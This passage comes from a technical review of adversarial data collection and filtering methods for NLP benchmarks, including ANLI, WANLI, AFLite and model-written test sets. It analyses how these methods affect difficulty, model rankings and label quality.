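3. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If it was wrong, the worker explained why it might have failed.
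4. Two other workers checked each example that had fooled the model, and a third broke ties. The researchers discarded examples whose label was still in dispute.
5. The researchers trained a stronger model on the enlarged data and used it in the next round.

In one passage, a goose ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it neutral.

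In the table below, an apparent error is an example on which the model disagreed with the writer. The error is confirmed if the other workers agreed with the writer.

| Round | Adversary model | Source of passages | Training examples | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, also trained on fact-checking data and round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 16.6% | 8.1% |
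| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, also trained on round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and how-to texts | 100,459 | 17.5% | 8.6% |

In the last two rounds, the system picked one of the RoBERTa models at random for each attempt, so that writers couldn't simply learn one model's quirks.

About half of the apparent errors in those rounds were not confirmed when checked. A writer who looks for a model's errors also finds examples with doubtful labels, as a filter does, and the model's real mistakes become rarer as it improves. Between the first and second rounds, confirmed errors fell by more than half, but unconfirmed ones fell only from 11.4% to 8.5% of all examples. Without validation, a dataset written against a strong model could consist largely of examples with disputed labels.

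Nie and colleagues made the test sets entirely from confirmed model errors, so the model that served as the first round's adversary scores zero on that round's test set. The training sets also include attempts that failed to fool the model. Training on all three rounds raised BERT's accuracy on the ANLI tests from 19.8% to 50.5%, while its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI fell by at most about a point. Models can evidently learn from adversarial examples, but no group of workers wrote about the same passages without a model, so the experiment can't show whether BERT would have learned as much from ordinary examples.

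### What an opponent does to training data

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran that comparison as a randomised experiment. The experiment involved 984 Mechanical Turk workers, 741 of whom wrote questions. It cost about $50,000 and took seven months.

Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned writers to work against one of two language models, BERT or ELECTRA, or without a model. Each writer saw the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and marked the answers in the text. All three groups had the same passages, nearly the same instructions and the same base pay of $0.75 per passage. Writers who faced a model also earned $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay.

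Each group wrote about 50,000 questions. From those written against BERT, the researchers made one training set of questions that had fooled it and another of questions chosen at random, regardless of whether they had fooled it. A third set came from the group without a model. All three sets had the same size, about 11,300 questions, and the same number of questions per passage. Comparing them therefore separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that did. The table gives the percentage of questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right after training on each set. The last column is for Natural Questions, an older dataset.

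| Training questions | Questions that fooled BERT | Ordinary questions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 42.9 | 74.4 | 51.0 |
| Written against BERT, chosen at random | 48.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| Written against BERT, only those that fooled it | 49.2 | 67.9 | 41.4 |

Having writers try to fool BERT raised accuracy on the adversarial test by five points and lowered it by less than two on the other tests. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT raised accuracy on the adversarial test by about one more point, but lowered it by another 4.6 points on ordinary questions and 9.2 on Natural Questions. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT instead of RoBERTa, keeping only those questions lowered accuracy on ordinary questions even more, though BERT's scores varied widely between runs.

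Tests on other researchers' data gave similar results. On three older adversarial test sets, RoBERTa scored six to nine points higher when trained on the questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary ones. On 12 out-of-domain datasets, which include trivia, biomedical and textbook questions, training on the ordinary questions usually produced the better model.

This experiment evaluates the questions as training data, not as test data. Questions that teach a model little about ordinary text may still expose its weaknesses well, and the study doesn't measure whether they rank models fairly.

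Judging by the size of the BERT sets, about 27% of the questions written against BERT succeeded. Not counting validation, at $0.15 per question plus the bonus, each successful question cost roughly $0.70, compared with $0.15 for an ordinary question.

Adversarial data collection may need more than one round to help. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, collected NLI hypotheses over 20 rounds of about a day each. One group of workers wrote without a model, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs, each labelled "entailed" or "not entailed". Eight researchers wrote the test set of about 1,000 hypotheses on these paragraphs without a model, and crowdworkers labelled 93.2% of them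 correctly.

The data written without a model gave the best results for the first four rounds, after which accuracy levelled off. By round 20, the model trained on data written against the changing opponent made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on data written without a model. It also beat the model trained on data written against the fixed opponent (p < 0.05). The data written against the changing opponent had more varied words and sentence structures and fewer artifacts.

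Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, so their result fits the early part of this curve. But the studies also measured different things, since Wallace and colleagues tested new hypotheses about paragraphs the models had trained on, while Kaushik and colleagues' out-of-domain tests used unfamiliar texts. Wallace and colleagues also collected 1,100 hypotheses per paragraph from each group. At that rate, covering Kaushik and colleagues' 10,000 passages would take 11 million hypotheses. The long-run advantage may hold with fewer hypotheses per passage, but Wallace and colleagues' experiment doesn't show this.

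### An assistant for the writer

Writing questions to fool a model is slow, so Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, gave crowdworkers a second model as an assistant. A worker marked an answer in a Wikipedia passage, the assistant proposed a question, and the worker could accept, edit or reject it. The researchers randomly assigned workers to 20 versions of the task and collected 2,000 validated questions for each.

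The assistant sped up annotation by more than 30% and, in some versions, raised the rate of questions that fooled the model more than fivefold. But where workers wrote ordinary questions, the two gains came from different settings:

| How the assistant chose its suggestions | Seconds per question | Questions that fooled a strong model |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 57.2 | 0.63% |
| The likeliest question | 37.5 | 0.62% |
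| Questions the model got wrong | 55.6 | 4.02% |

Annotators could accept likely questions quickly, but these were no harder than before. Suggestions that had already fooled the model were much harder but saved almost no time, perhaps because more of them needed correcting.

Before testing the assistant, Bartolo and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial writing, and their result seems to contradict Kaushik and colleagues'. On the same collection of out-of-domain tests, a model trained on adversarial questions scored 58.8 and one trained on ordinary questions scored 52.0. Bartolo and colleagues point out that their training sets were small, and adversarial data help most when data are scarce. Another likely reason is that fewer than 2% of their adversarial questions fooled the model. Their training set is therefore more like Kaushik and colleagues' random selection, which did little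 harm on other tests, than like the set containing only questions that fooled the model, which did a lot.

### Sentence pairs that nobody wrote to order

Designers can try to avoid the effects of writers' habits by producing sentence pairs automatically. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* compares the MNLI protocol with two automatic methods, in which workers only labelled the pairs. One method took a random sentence from a news archive or Wikipedia, searched for similar sentences and kept the best matches. The other took an English sentence from Wikipedia, found a similar one in German, French, Indonesian, Japanese or Czech, and translated the match into English by machine.

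Workers earned $0.40 for each hypothesis they wrote about news and $0.30 for each one about Wikipedia, but only $0.175 and $0.15 for each label, so the same budget bought more than twice as many automatic pairs. The first score in the table below is RoBERTa's average accuracy on nine NLI test sets. The last two columns show how training on each dataset beforehand changed the average scores of BERT and RoBERTa on five other language tasks.

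| Training data | Pairs | NLI average | Other tasks, BERT | Other tasks, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, written by people | 2,734 | 56.6 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| News, matched by similarity | 6,627 | 52.8 | +0.5 | −3.9 |
| Wikipedia, written by people | 2,740 | 53.6 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| Wikipedia, matched by similarity | 6,174 | 53.8 | +0.9 | −5.3 |
| Wikipedia, translated | 6,189 | 48.7 | +0.6 | −3.7 |

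The paper calls these results "clearly negative", which is fair for the translated pairs, the matched news pairs and RoBERTa's results on other tasks. But on the NLI tests, the matched Wikipedia pairs did as well as the written ones for the same money, and with BERT all five datasets gave nearly the same result on other tasks. The tie on Wikipedia is an average over tests with large differences. Written pairs were 11 to 15 points better on the new human-written tests, while matched pairs were 3 to 8 points better on the three automatic tests and 11 points better on MNLI. A method's ranking therefore depends partly on which tests are averaged.

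Automatic matching also made word overlap a clue to the label. Two sentences that people wrote independently seldom entail each other unless they say almost the same thing, so a pair that shares many words is probably an entailment. In one entailed pair, both sentences report that GrandMet owns Burger King and Pillsbury, and they differ only in how they describe Pillsbury. Overlap is the number of different words the two sentences share, divided by the number of different words in the pair. In the matched Wikipedia pairs, it averaged 52.7% for entailments and 31.7% for contradictions, compared with 31.2% and 23.4% in the written pairs.

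Writing produces a weaker version of the same clue, the one that HANS tests for. The hypothesis-only test can't detect this clue, which lies in the relation between the two sentences. Models trained on the automatic pairs averaged 33% to 35% when given only the hypotheses, close to chance.

### Models that write and people who revise

For WANLI, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 imitate the MNLI pairs about which a RoBERTa model had been most uncertain during training, because earlier work had linked such pairs to more robust models. They grouped each pair with the four most similar pairs with the same label and asked GPT-3 for five new pairs like them. One group contains a pair in which a 5 percent chance that a part has no defects means a 95 percent chance that it has one. From that group, GPT-3 wrote a pair in which 1 percent of seats are vacant and 99 percent are occupied.

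To choose among the new pairs, Liu and colleagues ran each one through the versions of RoBERTa that they had saved during training. They calculated

σ = max over labels y of the standard deviation of p(y | pair) across the saved versions

and kept the half with the highest values. If the probability of entailment is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 in three successive versions, its standard deviation is about 0.21. If it stays near 0.9, the standard deviation is close to zero, and the filter probably discards the pair.

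The two workers who labelled each surviving pair could also revise it, but were told to change as little as possible because too much freedom might bring back writers' habits. Only 3.54% of the 107,885 final pairs were revised, so GPT-3 wrote nearly all of the text and people supplied the labels. RoBERTa did better on eight out-of-domain tests when trained on WANLI than on MNLI, which is four times larger, with gains of 11% on HANS and 9% on ANLI.

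The result doesn't show that GPT-3 writes better examples than people. WANLI copies the patterns of a selected part of MNLI and was also filtered, whereas the MNLI data used for comparison were unselected. A fair test would have had people write new pairs from the same starting groups and applied the same filter to them.

WANLI's labels are also better suited to training than to testing. For unrevised pairs, the workers' agreement was 0.60 as measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Given WANLI's mix of labels, this means they chose the same label about 76% of the time. When two workers disagreed, Liu and colleagues picked one of their labels at random. Random choices may do little harm in a large training set, but in a test set they cause some correct answers to be marked wrong.

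### Model-written versions of two reading tests

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading benchmarks, DROP and CondaQA. Crowdworkers had written the originals in 2019 and 2022, before chatbots made it easy for workers to use a model secretly. DROP tests counting, comparison and arithmetic, and CondaQA tests the implications of negation. One CondaQA passage says that nearly all of a man's possessions were destroyed except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar after the fire. CondaQA also has edited versions of each passage, some of which change the answer.

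The instructions for crowdworkers worked poorly as prompts, so Gill and colleagues wrote new ones. At first, only 37.5% of the CondaQA questions and 25% of the DROP questions were valid under the original guidelines. The researchers then had the model write eight questions per passage and used further model calls to check each question for specific faults. The share of valid questions rose to 72.8% for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP. A prompt that listed types of reasoning helped with DROP but made the CondaQA questions much worse.

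One of the researchers made those judgments, and accepted 77.4% of a sample of the model's CondaQA questions as valid. Sixteen other language researchers, who compared model-written and original questions without knowing which were which, accepted 64.5% of the same sample. But they accepted only 58.1% of the original CondaQA questions, so by this measure the model's questions were no worse than the crowdworkers'.

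Gill and colleagues conclude that researchers generally preferred the model's work, but the samples are very small. The percentages correspond to 11 wins and 10 losses for the model's CondaQA questions and 8 wins and 6 losses for its DROP questions, with the rest ties. For edits, the model won 10 to 6 when paraphrasing a negation and lost 11 to 6 when adding a reasoning step to a question.

Gill and colleagues kept only valid questions for which at least two of three paid readers agreed on the answer. To compare difficulty, they then tested five models on the original and new questions. They scored CondaQA by accuracy and DROP by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

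| Model | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, original | DROP, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the model-written questions. The gap on DROP is 17 to 24 points, but much of it may have little to do with who wrote the questions. The original DROP questions came from a subset that other researchers had chosen for editing, and they were unusually hard. On 1,000 questions from the regular DROP test set, GPT-4o scored 83.1, less than two points below its score on the model-written version. The two sets also differ in that the original DROP writers had to produce questions that an older model, BiDAF, could not answer, while Gill and colleagues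 used no adversary.

CondaQA is a fairer comparison, with an average gap of about seven points. The size of the gap is uncertain because, with only 59 model-written questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about five points. On a stricter measure, which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly for the original passage and all three edits, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and o3-mini again did better on the new version. Qwen did about equally well on both, and Llama did much worse on the new version (36.4% versus 51.2%).

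The evidence suggests that model-written questions are somewhat easier, but it is less conclusive than the paper implies. Gill and colleagues suspect that breaking the task into small steps in the prompts made the questions simple as well as valid. The CondaQA questions written by GPT-4-Turbo averaged 18 words, and those written by people averaged 27. GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and newer ones might write harder questions.

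### Whether the rankings carry over

A test that is too easy can still rank models correctly. On CondaQA, however, GPT-4o ranked last on the original questions and first on the model-written ones. Gill and colleagues infer that model-written tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. But the five models ranked in the same order on both versions of DROP, and the differences on CondaQA were small given how few questions there were.

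Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, found better agreement between model-written and original questions in a larger comparison. For passages from 12 question-answering datasets, they had a model list the topics in each passage, then write a question, an answer and a justification for each topic. They tested 13 models on these questions and on the datasets' original ones. When a mix of five models wrote the multiple-choice questions, the rank correlation between the 13 models' results on the two sets was 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation between accuracies was lower, at 0.74.

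Two features of the experiment made agreement more likely. First, the 13 models ranged from one with three billion parameters to some of OpenAI's stronger systems of the time, and almost any reasonable test will separate models that far apart. Gill and colleagues compared five much more similar models. Second, a language model had rewritten most of the human questions to make sense without the passage and had added wrong answer options, so these questions were partly machine-made. With open-ended questions, the rank correlation for the same mix of writers fell to 0.61.

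The choice of writer also mattered. The questions from GPT-4.1-mini were so easy that all models scored near 100%, and its accuracy correlation was only 0.28. Its questions were also very long, and Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the extra detail prompts the model to recall the answer. In CondaQA, by contrast, the easier questions were the shorter ones, but models answering CondaQA have the passage in front of them. The models in this experiment had to answer from memory, so any detail in the question was a hint.

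The type of system being compared can matter more than the number of questions. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) examined question-answering systems that look up documents before they reply. For each of four sources, it compared about 100 human questions with 100 that GPT-4o wrote from documents in the same collection. Two of the sources were questions that users had asked a company's chatbots.

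When the systems differed only in how many passages they retrieved and how strict the search was, the two kinds of question mostly gave similar rankings. When the systems used different language models to write the answers, the rankings often disagreed and were sometimes reversed. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's style favoured certain models, and three of the five models they compared came from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-4o. However, each ranking had only four or five systems, so swapping just two of them changes the correlation a great deal.

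The systems also scored higher on the machine-written questions, which were specific and technical and could often be answered from the best-matching passage alone. Real users asked vaguer questions, which the systems answered better when they retrieved more passages.

### Clues and variety in machine-written text

Text written by models also contains recurring patterns, and the prompt can create them. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) is a library classification benchmark built from 62,899 documents that 25 language models wrote on request. The name of the document's subject class appeared in 23.4% of these documents, compared with 9.0% of passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of human-written books. When only the first 200 words were counted, to rule out differences in length, the figures were 19.1% and 6.1%.

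To measure the effect, Bommarito deleted the words in each document that belonged to its labels, and compared this with deleting the same number of random words. Removing the label words lowered the classification score by 3.4 points on the machine-written documents and 1.2 points on the Gutenberg passages, while removing random words made almost no difference.

The problem came partly from the prompts, which paraphrased the genres and subjects but gave the topics as exact phrases that the models copied. Telling the writing model not to use these phrases as labels reduced the share of documents that repeated a topic from 82.2% to 4.4% with one model and from 61.5% to 23.1% with another. Prompts can evidently give models shared habits, as instructions do with crowdworkers. An advantage of using models is that a designer who finds such a problem can correct the prompt and generate the data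 again in a day.

As in the other comparisons, rankings were more consistent than scores. The rank correlation between results on SHELF and on the Gutenberg passages was 0.87, and deleting the label words lowered it only to 0.83.

Diversity has received less attention than validity or difficulty, and Gill and colleagues did not measure it. Majurski and Matuszek used embeddings to measure how similar each benchmark's questions were to one another. Most models wrote questions about as varied as people's, but GPT-4.1's were less varied, though clear and correct. All the writers worked from the same passages, so this measure probably reflects the passages' topics more than the kinds of reasoning the questions require, and it could miss a writer that asks for a date in every question.

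### What is left for people to do

Models can write test questions cheaply. In Majurski and Matuszek's experiments, a run with the most expensive question-writing model cost about $16, half of it for testing models on the questions. But the researchers read 120 questions that a model had written from textbooks and found that nine had a faulty question or answer. If the scoring marks a correct reply to each of those as wrong, a perfect model would score about 92.5%. Majurski and Matuszek accept that their method is not yet suitable for evaluating the strongest models.

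Most of the money goes to checking. Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for 1,242 answers from human readers, or about $4.20 for three answers to one question. That is more than twice the $1.75 that a finished question cost, without such validation, in the baseline of Nangia and colleagues' trial. One of Gill's team had also judged 421 questions and 926 edits by hand while developing the prompts. For *MotiveBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about people's motives, the researchers corrected every model-written question themselves, which took about six minutes each. At $15 an hour that would be $1.50 per question, and researchers usually earn more. Some of the questions had no answer that people agreed on.

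Asking a model for harder questions may not help much, because models estimate difficulty poorly. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared models' difficulty ratings with data from a large reading and writing exam. GPT-4.1 did best, with a weighted agreement of 0.578, where 1 is perfect. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate how hard the items were for students.

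## Experiments on filtered test sets: difficulty, rankings and label quality

Models are poor at predicting how hard a question will be, but a designer can find out by having a model answer it. Filters such as AFLite use this approach to delete examples that are easy for a chosen adversary model. Critics expected the remaining examples to be unfair to the adversary and to include too many doubtful labels. Researchers have since tested both predictions on existing benchmarks.

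### SNLI before and after AFLite

Le Bras and colleagues made three filtered versions of SNLI, using embeddings from ESIM, BERT and RoBERTa respectively. The RoBERTa version kept about 92,000 of the 550,000 training examples. The researchers trained models on the remaining examples and tested them on validation examples that had passed the same filter. As a control, they trained the same models on 92,000 random examples and left the test set unfiltered. The table gives accuracy in percent.

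| Filter | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 72.0 | 88.1 |
| Random cut | 86.0 | 87.6 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 88.1 |
| ESIM embeddings | 61.5 | 74.7 | 78.9 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| BERT embeddings | 54.2 | 61.8 | 71.4 | 49.5 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa embeddings | 51.9 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 48.5 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa lost 30 points with the strictest filter and only 4.3 with the random cut, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop. A simpler filter, which deleted the most predictable examples in one pass with one model, left RoBERTa at 72.1% on a set of the same size. AFLite's repeated rounds therefore lowered its score by almost ten more points.

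Part of the fall clearly comes from removing clues. The hypothesis-only score dropped by 23.5 points, and the deleted examples that Le Bras and colleagues print contain the patterns that Gururangan and colleagues had found. In one contradiction, a woman is preparing to sleep on a treadmill, and in another, the cat is not catching a treat. In a neutral hypothesis, three men are watching tennis "because their brother is playing".

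But the filter also deleted sound, easy examples. In one, the premise is that a little girl with a hat sits in the sand, and the hypothesis is that she is wearing a hat. Some of the examples it kept have questionable labels. In one, the premise is that an older gentleman is speaking at a podium, and the hypothesis that a man is giving a speech is labeled neutral, though many readers would call it an entailment.

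Comparing the three filters helps to separate the two effects. The filter based on ESIM, the weakest model, lowered the hypothesis-only score by 18.4 points. Replacing ESIM with RoBERTa lowered that score by only another 5.1 points, but it lowered the accuracy of the RoBERTa model that saw both sentences by a further 16.3 points. The stronger filter therefore mostly deleted examples that RoBERTa solved by comparing the sentences. Some of those examples may contain clues that the hypothesis-only test can't detect, such as words that appear in both sentences, and others may require inference that RoBERTa could do.

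Le Bras and colleagues note that the filtered data contain many more neutral examples than contradictions, so always answering "neutral" would probably be right more than a third of the time. They don't give the exact share of each label, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 48.5% score reflects surviving clues.

The human scores also need care, because nobody took the filtered test. Le Bras and colleagues calculated them from the five labels that came with each SNLI validation example. The correct label is the one that at least three of the five annotators chose, so the human score can't fall below 60%, however confusing the examples are. It was 28.1 points above that floor before filtering and 17.8 after, a loss of more than a third, while RoBERTa lost about half of its margin over guessing. Filtering hurt the model more than people, but the difference is smaller than the raw losses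 of 30 points for RoBERTa and 10 for people suggest.

Results on two other datasets support the same mixed reading. Le Bras and colleagues write that, after filtering, RoBERTa's score fell from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Their table swaps the two datasets' names, but the text is probably right, since another team measured 89.6% for the same model on unfiltered MultiNLI. If so, the partial-input score fell by 15.9 points on MultiNLI but by only 4.5 on QNLI, and clues in the answer sentence alone explain little of the 16-point fall on QNLI.

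### Training on the surviving examples

If AFLite mainly removes clues, a model trained on the examples it keeps should do better on data from other sources. Le Bras and colleagues tested this with a milder filter that kept 182,000 SNLI examples. They trained RoBERTa five times on the full data and five times on the filtered data, then tested it on three collections of NLI examples that target particular weaknesses. The table gives mean accuracy ± standard deviation across the five runs.

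| Test | All 550,000 examples | 182,000 filtered examples |
|---|---|---|
| HANS: hypothesis reuses the premise's words | 88.4 ± 2.2 | 94.1 ± 3.5 |
| HANS: hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise | 28.2 ± 3.4 | 46.3 ± 6.0 |
| HANS: hypothesis is a grammatical unit of the premise | 21.7 ± 7.1 | 38.5 ± 15.2 |
| Diagnostics: world knowledge | 51.8 ± 1.6 | 53.9 ± 1.6 |
| Diagnostics: logic | 57.8 ± 1.7 | 58.7 ± 1.2 |
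| Diagnostics: who did what to whom | 72.6 ± 1.3 | 69.9 ± 0.9 |
| Diagnostics: word meaning | 65.7 ± 1.9 | 66.5 ± 1.7 |
| Stress tests: competence | 77.9 ± 2.5 | 79.1 ± 1.0 |
| Stress tests: distraction | 73.5 ± 2.9 | 72.0 ± 1.8 |
| Stress tests: typing errors and other noise | 79.8 ± 0.8 | 79.5 ± 0.4 |

Filtering raised accuracy on the three HANS tests by 6 to 18 points, though results varied a lot between runs. The gains were larger relative to a random sample of 182,000 examples, which scored 56.6%, 19.6% and 13.8%. On the other seven tests, filtering changed accuracy by less than three points. Le Bras and colleagues write that the filtered data always matched or beat the full data within the standard deviation, but the 2.7-point loss on the "who did what to whom" test is about twice the standard deviation. The random sample scored highest on world knowledge, at 56.4%.

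The HANS gains may not all come from better reasoning. Le Bras and colleagues used only the HANS examples in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. A model that had become more reluctant to answer "entailment" would score higher on those examples and lower on the rest, which they left out.

They also trained RoBERTa on SNLI and then on each round of ANLI. Starting with filtered SNLI raised accuracy on the three rounds by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points, but each figure comes from a single run.

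### Eighteen adversaries

The SNLI experiment filtered both the training and test data, so a low score could mean that the test was harder or that the model learned less from the training data. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, removed this ambiguity by filtering only the test data. They also used 18 adversaries, which let them see how much the result depended on the choice of adversary.

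Their models ranged from a small version of BERT that had read a million words to DeBERTa, one of the strongest models of 2021. The four datasets were SNLI, MNLI, CosmosQA and SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations. For each dataset, the procedure was as follows:

1. Phang and colleagues trained each of the 18 models on a small part of the training data, to obtain its embeddings.
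2. They ran AFLite on the training data with those embeddings. In every round, the same 64 classifiers also predicted the label of each validation example.
3. They deleted every validation example that at least three quarters of the classifiers got right. The validation examples never served to train a classifier.
4. Separately, they trained each model on the full, unfiltered training data and tested it on all 18 filtered validation sets.

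Each dataset therefore gives 324 pairings of an adversary with a tested model. Phang and colleagues averaged results over three training runs and three filtering runs. Every model was trained on the same unfiltered data, so a change in its score could come only from the test examples.

Most adversaries eliminated more than half of the validation examples in the first round. Almost every tested model did worse on the sets filtered by stronger adversaries. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model (chance is about 33%). The effect was smaller on CosmosQA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed well above chance.

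The weakest models, however, did slightly better on three of the datasets as the adversary got stronger. A weak adversary leaves in examples on which simple heuristics fail, and weak models rely on the same heuristics. A strong adversary answers many of those examples correctly, so AFLite removes them.

### What happens to the rankings

A harder test is useful for comparing models only if it ranks them meaningfully. Phang and colleagues found that rankings changed with the adversary, the model used to filter the test set, even when they excluded cases where a model was tested on a set filtered with that same model. The changes were greatest on SNLI and MNLI with strong adversaries. On CosmosQA and SocialIQA, the better models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order.

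Phang and colleagues suggest that the filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the models may be so close to guessing that chance decides their order. In either case, the ranking is of little use. On the hardest versions of SNLI and MNLI, all 18 models scored between 35% and 45%, so neighbours in the ranking were about 0.6 points apart on average. If such a set had 1,000 examples, the standard error of each score would be about 1.5 points.

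The order on SNLI is fragile partly because 15 of the 18 models were within 3.6 points of one another on the full validation set, before filtering. Even a random sample of the examples could reorder some of them. On the full CosmosQA set, by contrast, the models ranged from 41.6% to 87.6%, which may be why their order changed less after filtering.

Filtering by a model's own embeddings had a more systematic effect. Nearly every model dropped in rank on the set filtered with its embeddings, usually by several places, and none rose. The top-ranked model could not have risen, so its drop is weak evidence of this effect. But if filtering had only added noise to the rankings, some mid-ranked models should have risen on the sets filtered with their embeddings.

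The SNLI results of Le Bras and colleagues show the same penalty for the model used as the filter. BERT was 1.3 points behind RoBERTa on the unfiltered data, 4.2 points behind after filtering with ESIM, 5.6 after filtering with RoBERTa, and 9.6 after filtering with BERT itself. ESIM was furthest behind BERT, by 13.2 points, on the set filtered with ESIM. The order of the three models never changed, but the size of the gaps between them depended on the filter.

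### Agreement on the surviving labels

SNLI and MNLI record five people's labels for each validation example, so Phang and colleagues could check how well people agreed on the examples that remained after filtering with each adversary. The table shows the average agreement for some of the adversaries, in order of strength.

| Adversary | Agreement on surviving MNLI examples | Agreement on surviving SNLI examples |
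|---|---|---|
| None (all examples) | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Smallest BERT variant | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT, base size | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa, large size | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| Strongest DeBERTa | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Agreement on the examples deleted in the first round was about 90% for every adversary. The 88.1% agreement on the whole SNLI set is the same as the human score reported by Le Bras and colleagues, which suggests that both teams measured the share of the five labels that match the majority. If so, the 73.2% agreement on the surviving examples is low. A three-to-two vote counts as 60% and a unanimous one as 100%, so at most a third of these examples can be unanimous.

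Phang and colleagues can't tell whether people disagreed because the examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A hard test needs difficult examples with reliable labels. On an ambiguous example, marking a model wrong because it gave the answer that two out of five people chose measures very little. For these examples, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers are distributed.

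### How filtering concentrates wrong labels

Filtering can turn a small rate of labelling errors into a large one. Suppose 30 of a test set's 1,000 items (3%) have wrong labels, and the designer deletes every item that the adversary answers correctly. If the adversary gets 90% of the 970 correctly labelled items right, the filter removes 873 of them and leaves 97. Assume that all 30 mislabelled items stay, because the true answer to each counts as a mistake. The filtered set then has 127 items, and 23.6% of them have wrong labels. A model that always gave the true answer would score 76.4%.

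With e for the original share of wrong labels and a for the adversary's accuracy on sound items, the share of wrong labels after filtering is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The problem gets worse as adversaries improve. If e is still 3%, the result is as follows:

| Adversary's accuracy on sound items | Items left of 1,000 | Share with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 224 | 13% |
| 90% | 127 | 24% |
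| 95% | 79 | 38% |
| 99% | 40 | 76% |

AFLite is less extreme than this, since it stops when few examples are still easy to predict. Some wrong labels are also predictable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some of the errors it found to mechanical labelling rules, which a classifier can learn as easily as any other clue. A filter would then delete those mislabelled items along with the easy ones.

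Even so, the example is plausible for current models. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) looked for badly written and mislabelled questions in 15 benchmark sets. In four of them, including the arithmetic sets GSM8K and SVAMP, the share of faulty questions was larger than the reported error rates of leading models. A filter that kept only the questions such a model got wrong would therefore produce a set made up largely of faulty questions.

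Wrong labels can also favor less accurate models. The same audit, which used item response theory (a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and respondents' ability), examined reward models, which score other models' answers. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers. The audit suggests that this model had been exposed to the benchmark or tuned to it. On a filtered set with many wrong labels, such a model would rank above more accurate ones.

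*RankJudge* shows that the same errors do little harm when they are a small part of a larger set. The researchers had removed the hardest pairs because their labels were doubtful. Putting these pairs back hardly changed the ranking of models. The rank correlation was at least 0.997, and the same ten models stayed at the top. An automatic check had already removed most of the bad pairs, which limited the damage. A test set of only the hardest pairs would have had no easier pairs to dilute the remaining errors.

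### Test sets written against a model

Phang and colleagues also examined two datasets that people had written against live models, ANLI and AdversarialQA. AdversarialQA contains reading questions, with separate sets written against BiDAF (an older model), BERT and RoBERTa. They trained their models on ordinary data and tested them on the adversarial sets, using SNLI and MNLI as training data for ANLI and the question set SQuAD for AdversarialQA.

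On the first round of ANLI, written against BERT, about half of the models did no better than guessing, while the stronger ones were clearly above chance. On the second and third rounds, written against RoBERTa, only the largest DeBERTa models beat chance, and the large RoBERTa model scored well below it. Random guessing would score at chance, so the lower score must come from selecting examples against the model. Phang and colleagues had trained their own copy of RoBERTa without any ANLI data, so the selection also lowered the score of a separate model with the same origin as the adversary.

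On AdversarialQA, nearly all the models got more than 10% of the answers exactly right, and scores were generally lower on questions written against stronger models. Stronger models still tended to do better than weaker ones on both datasets, unlike on the most heavily filtered NLI sets. The difference may be due to the method or to the strength of the adversaries, because neither dataset used an adversary as strong as the largest DeBERTa. Only two of the 18 tested models had served as adversaries, so the evidence of a penalty for adversaries is weaker here than for AFLite.

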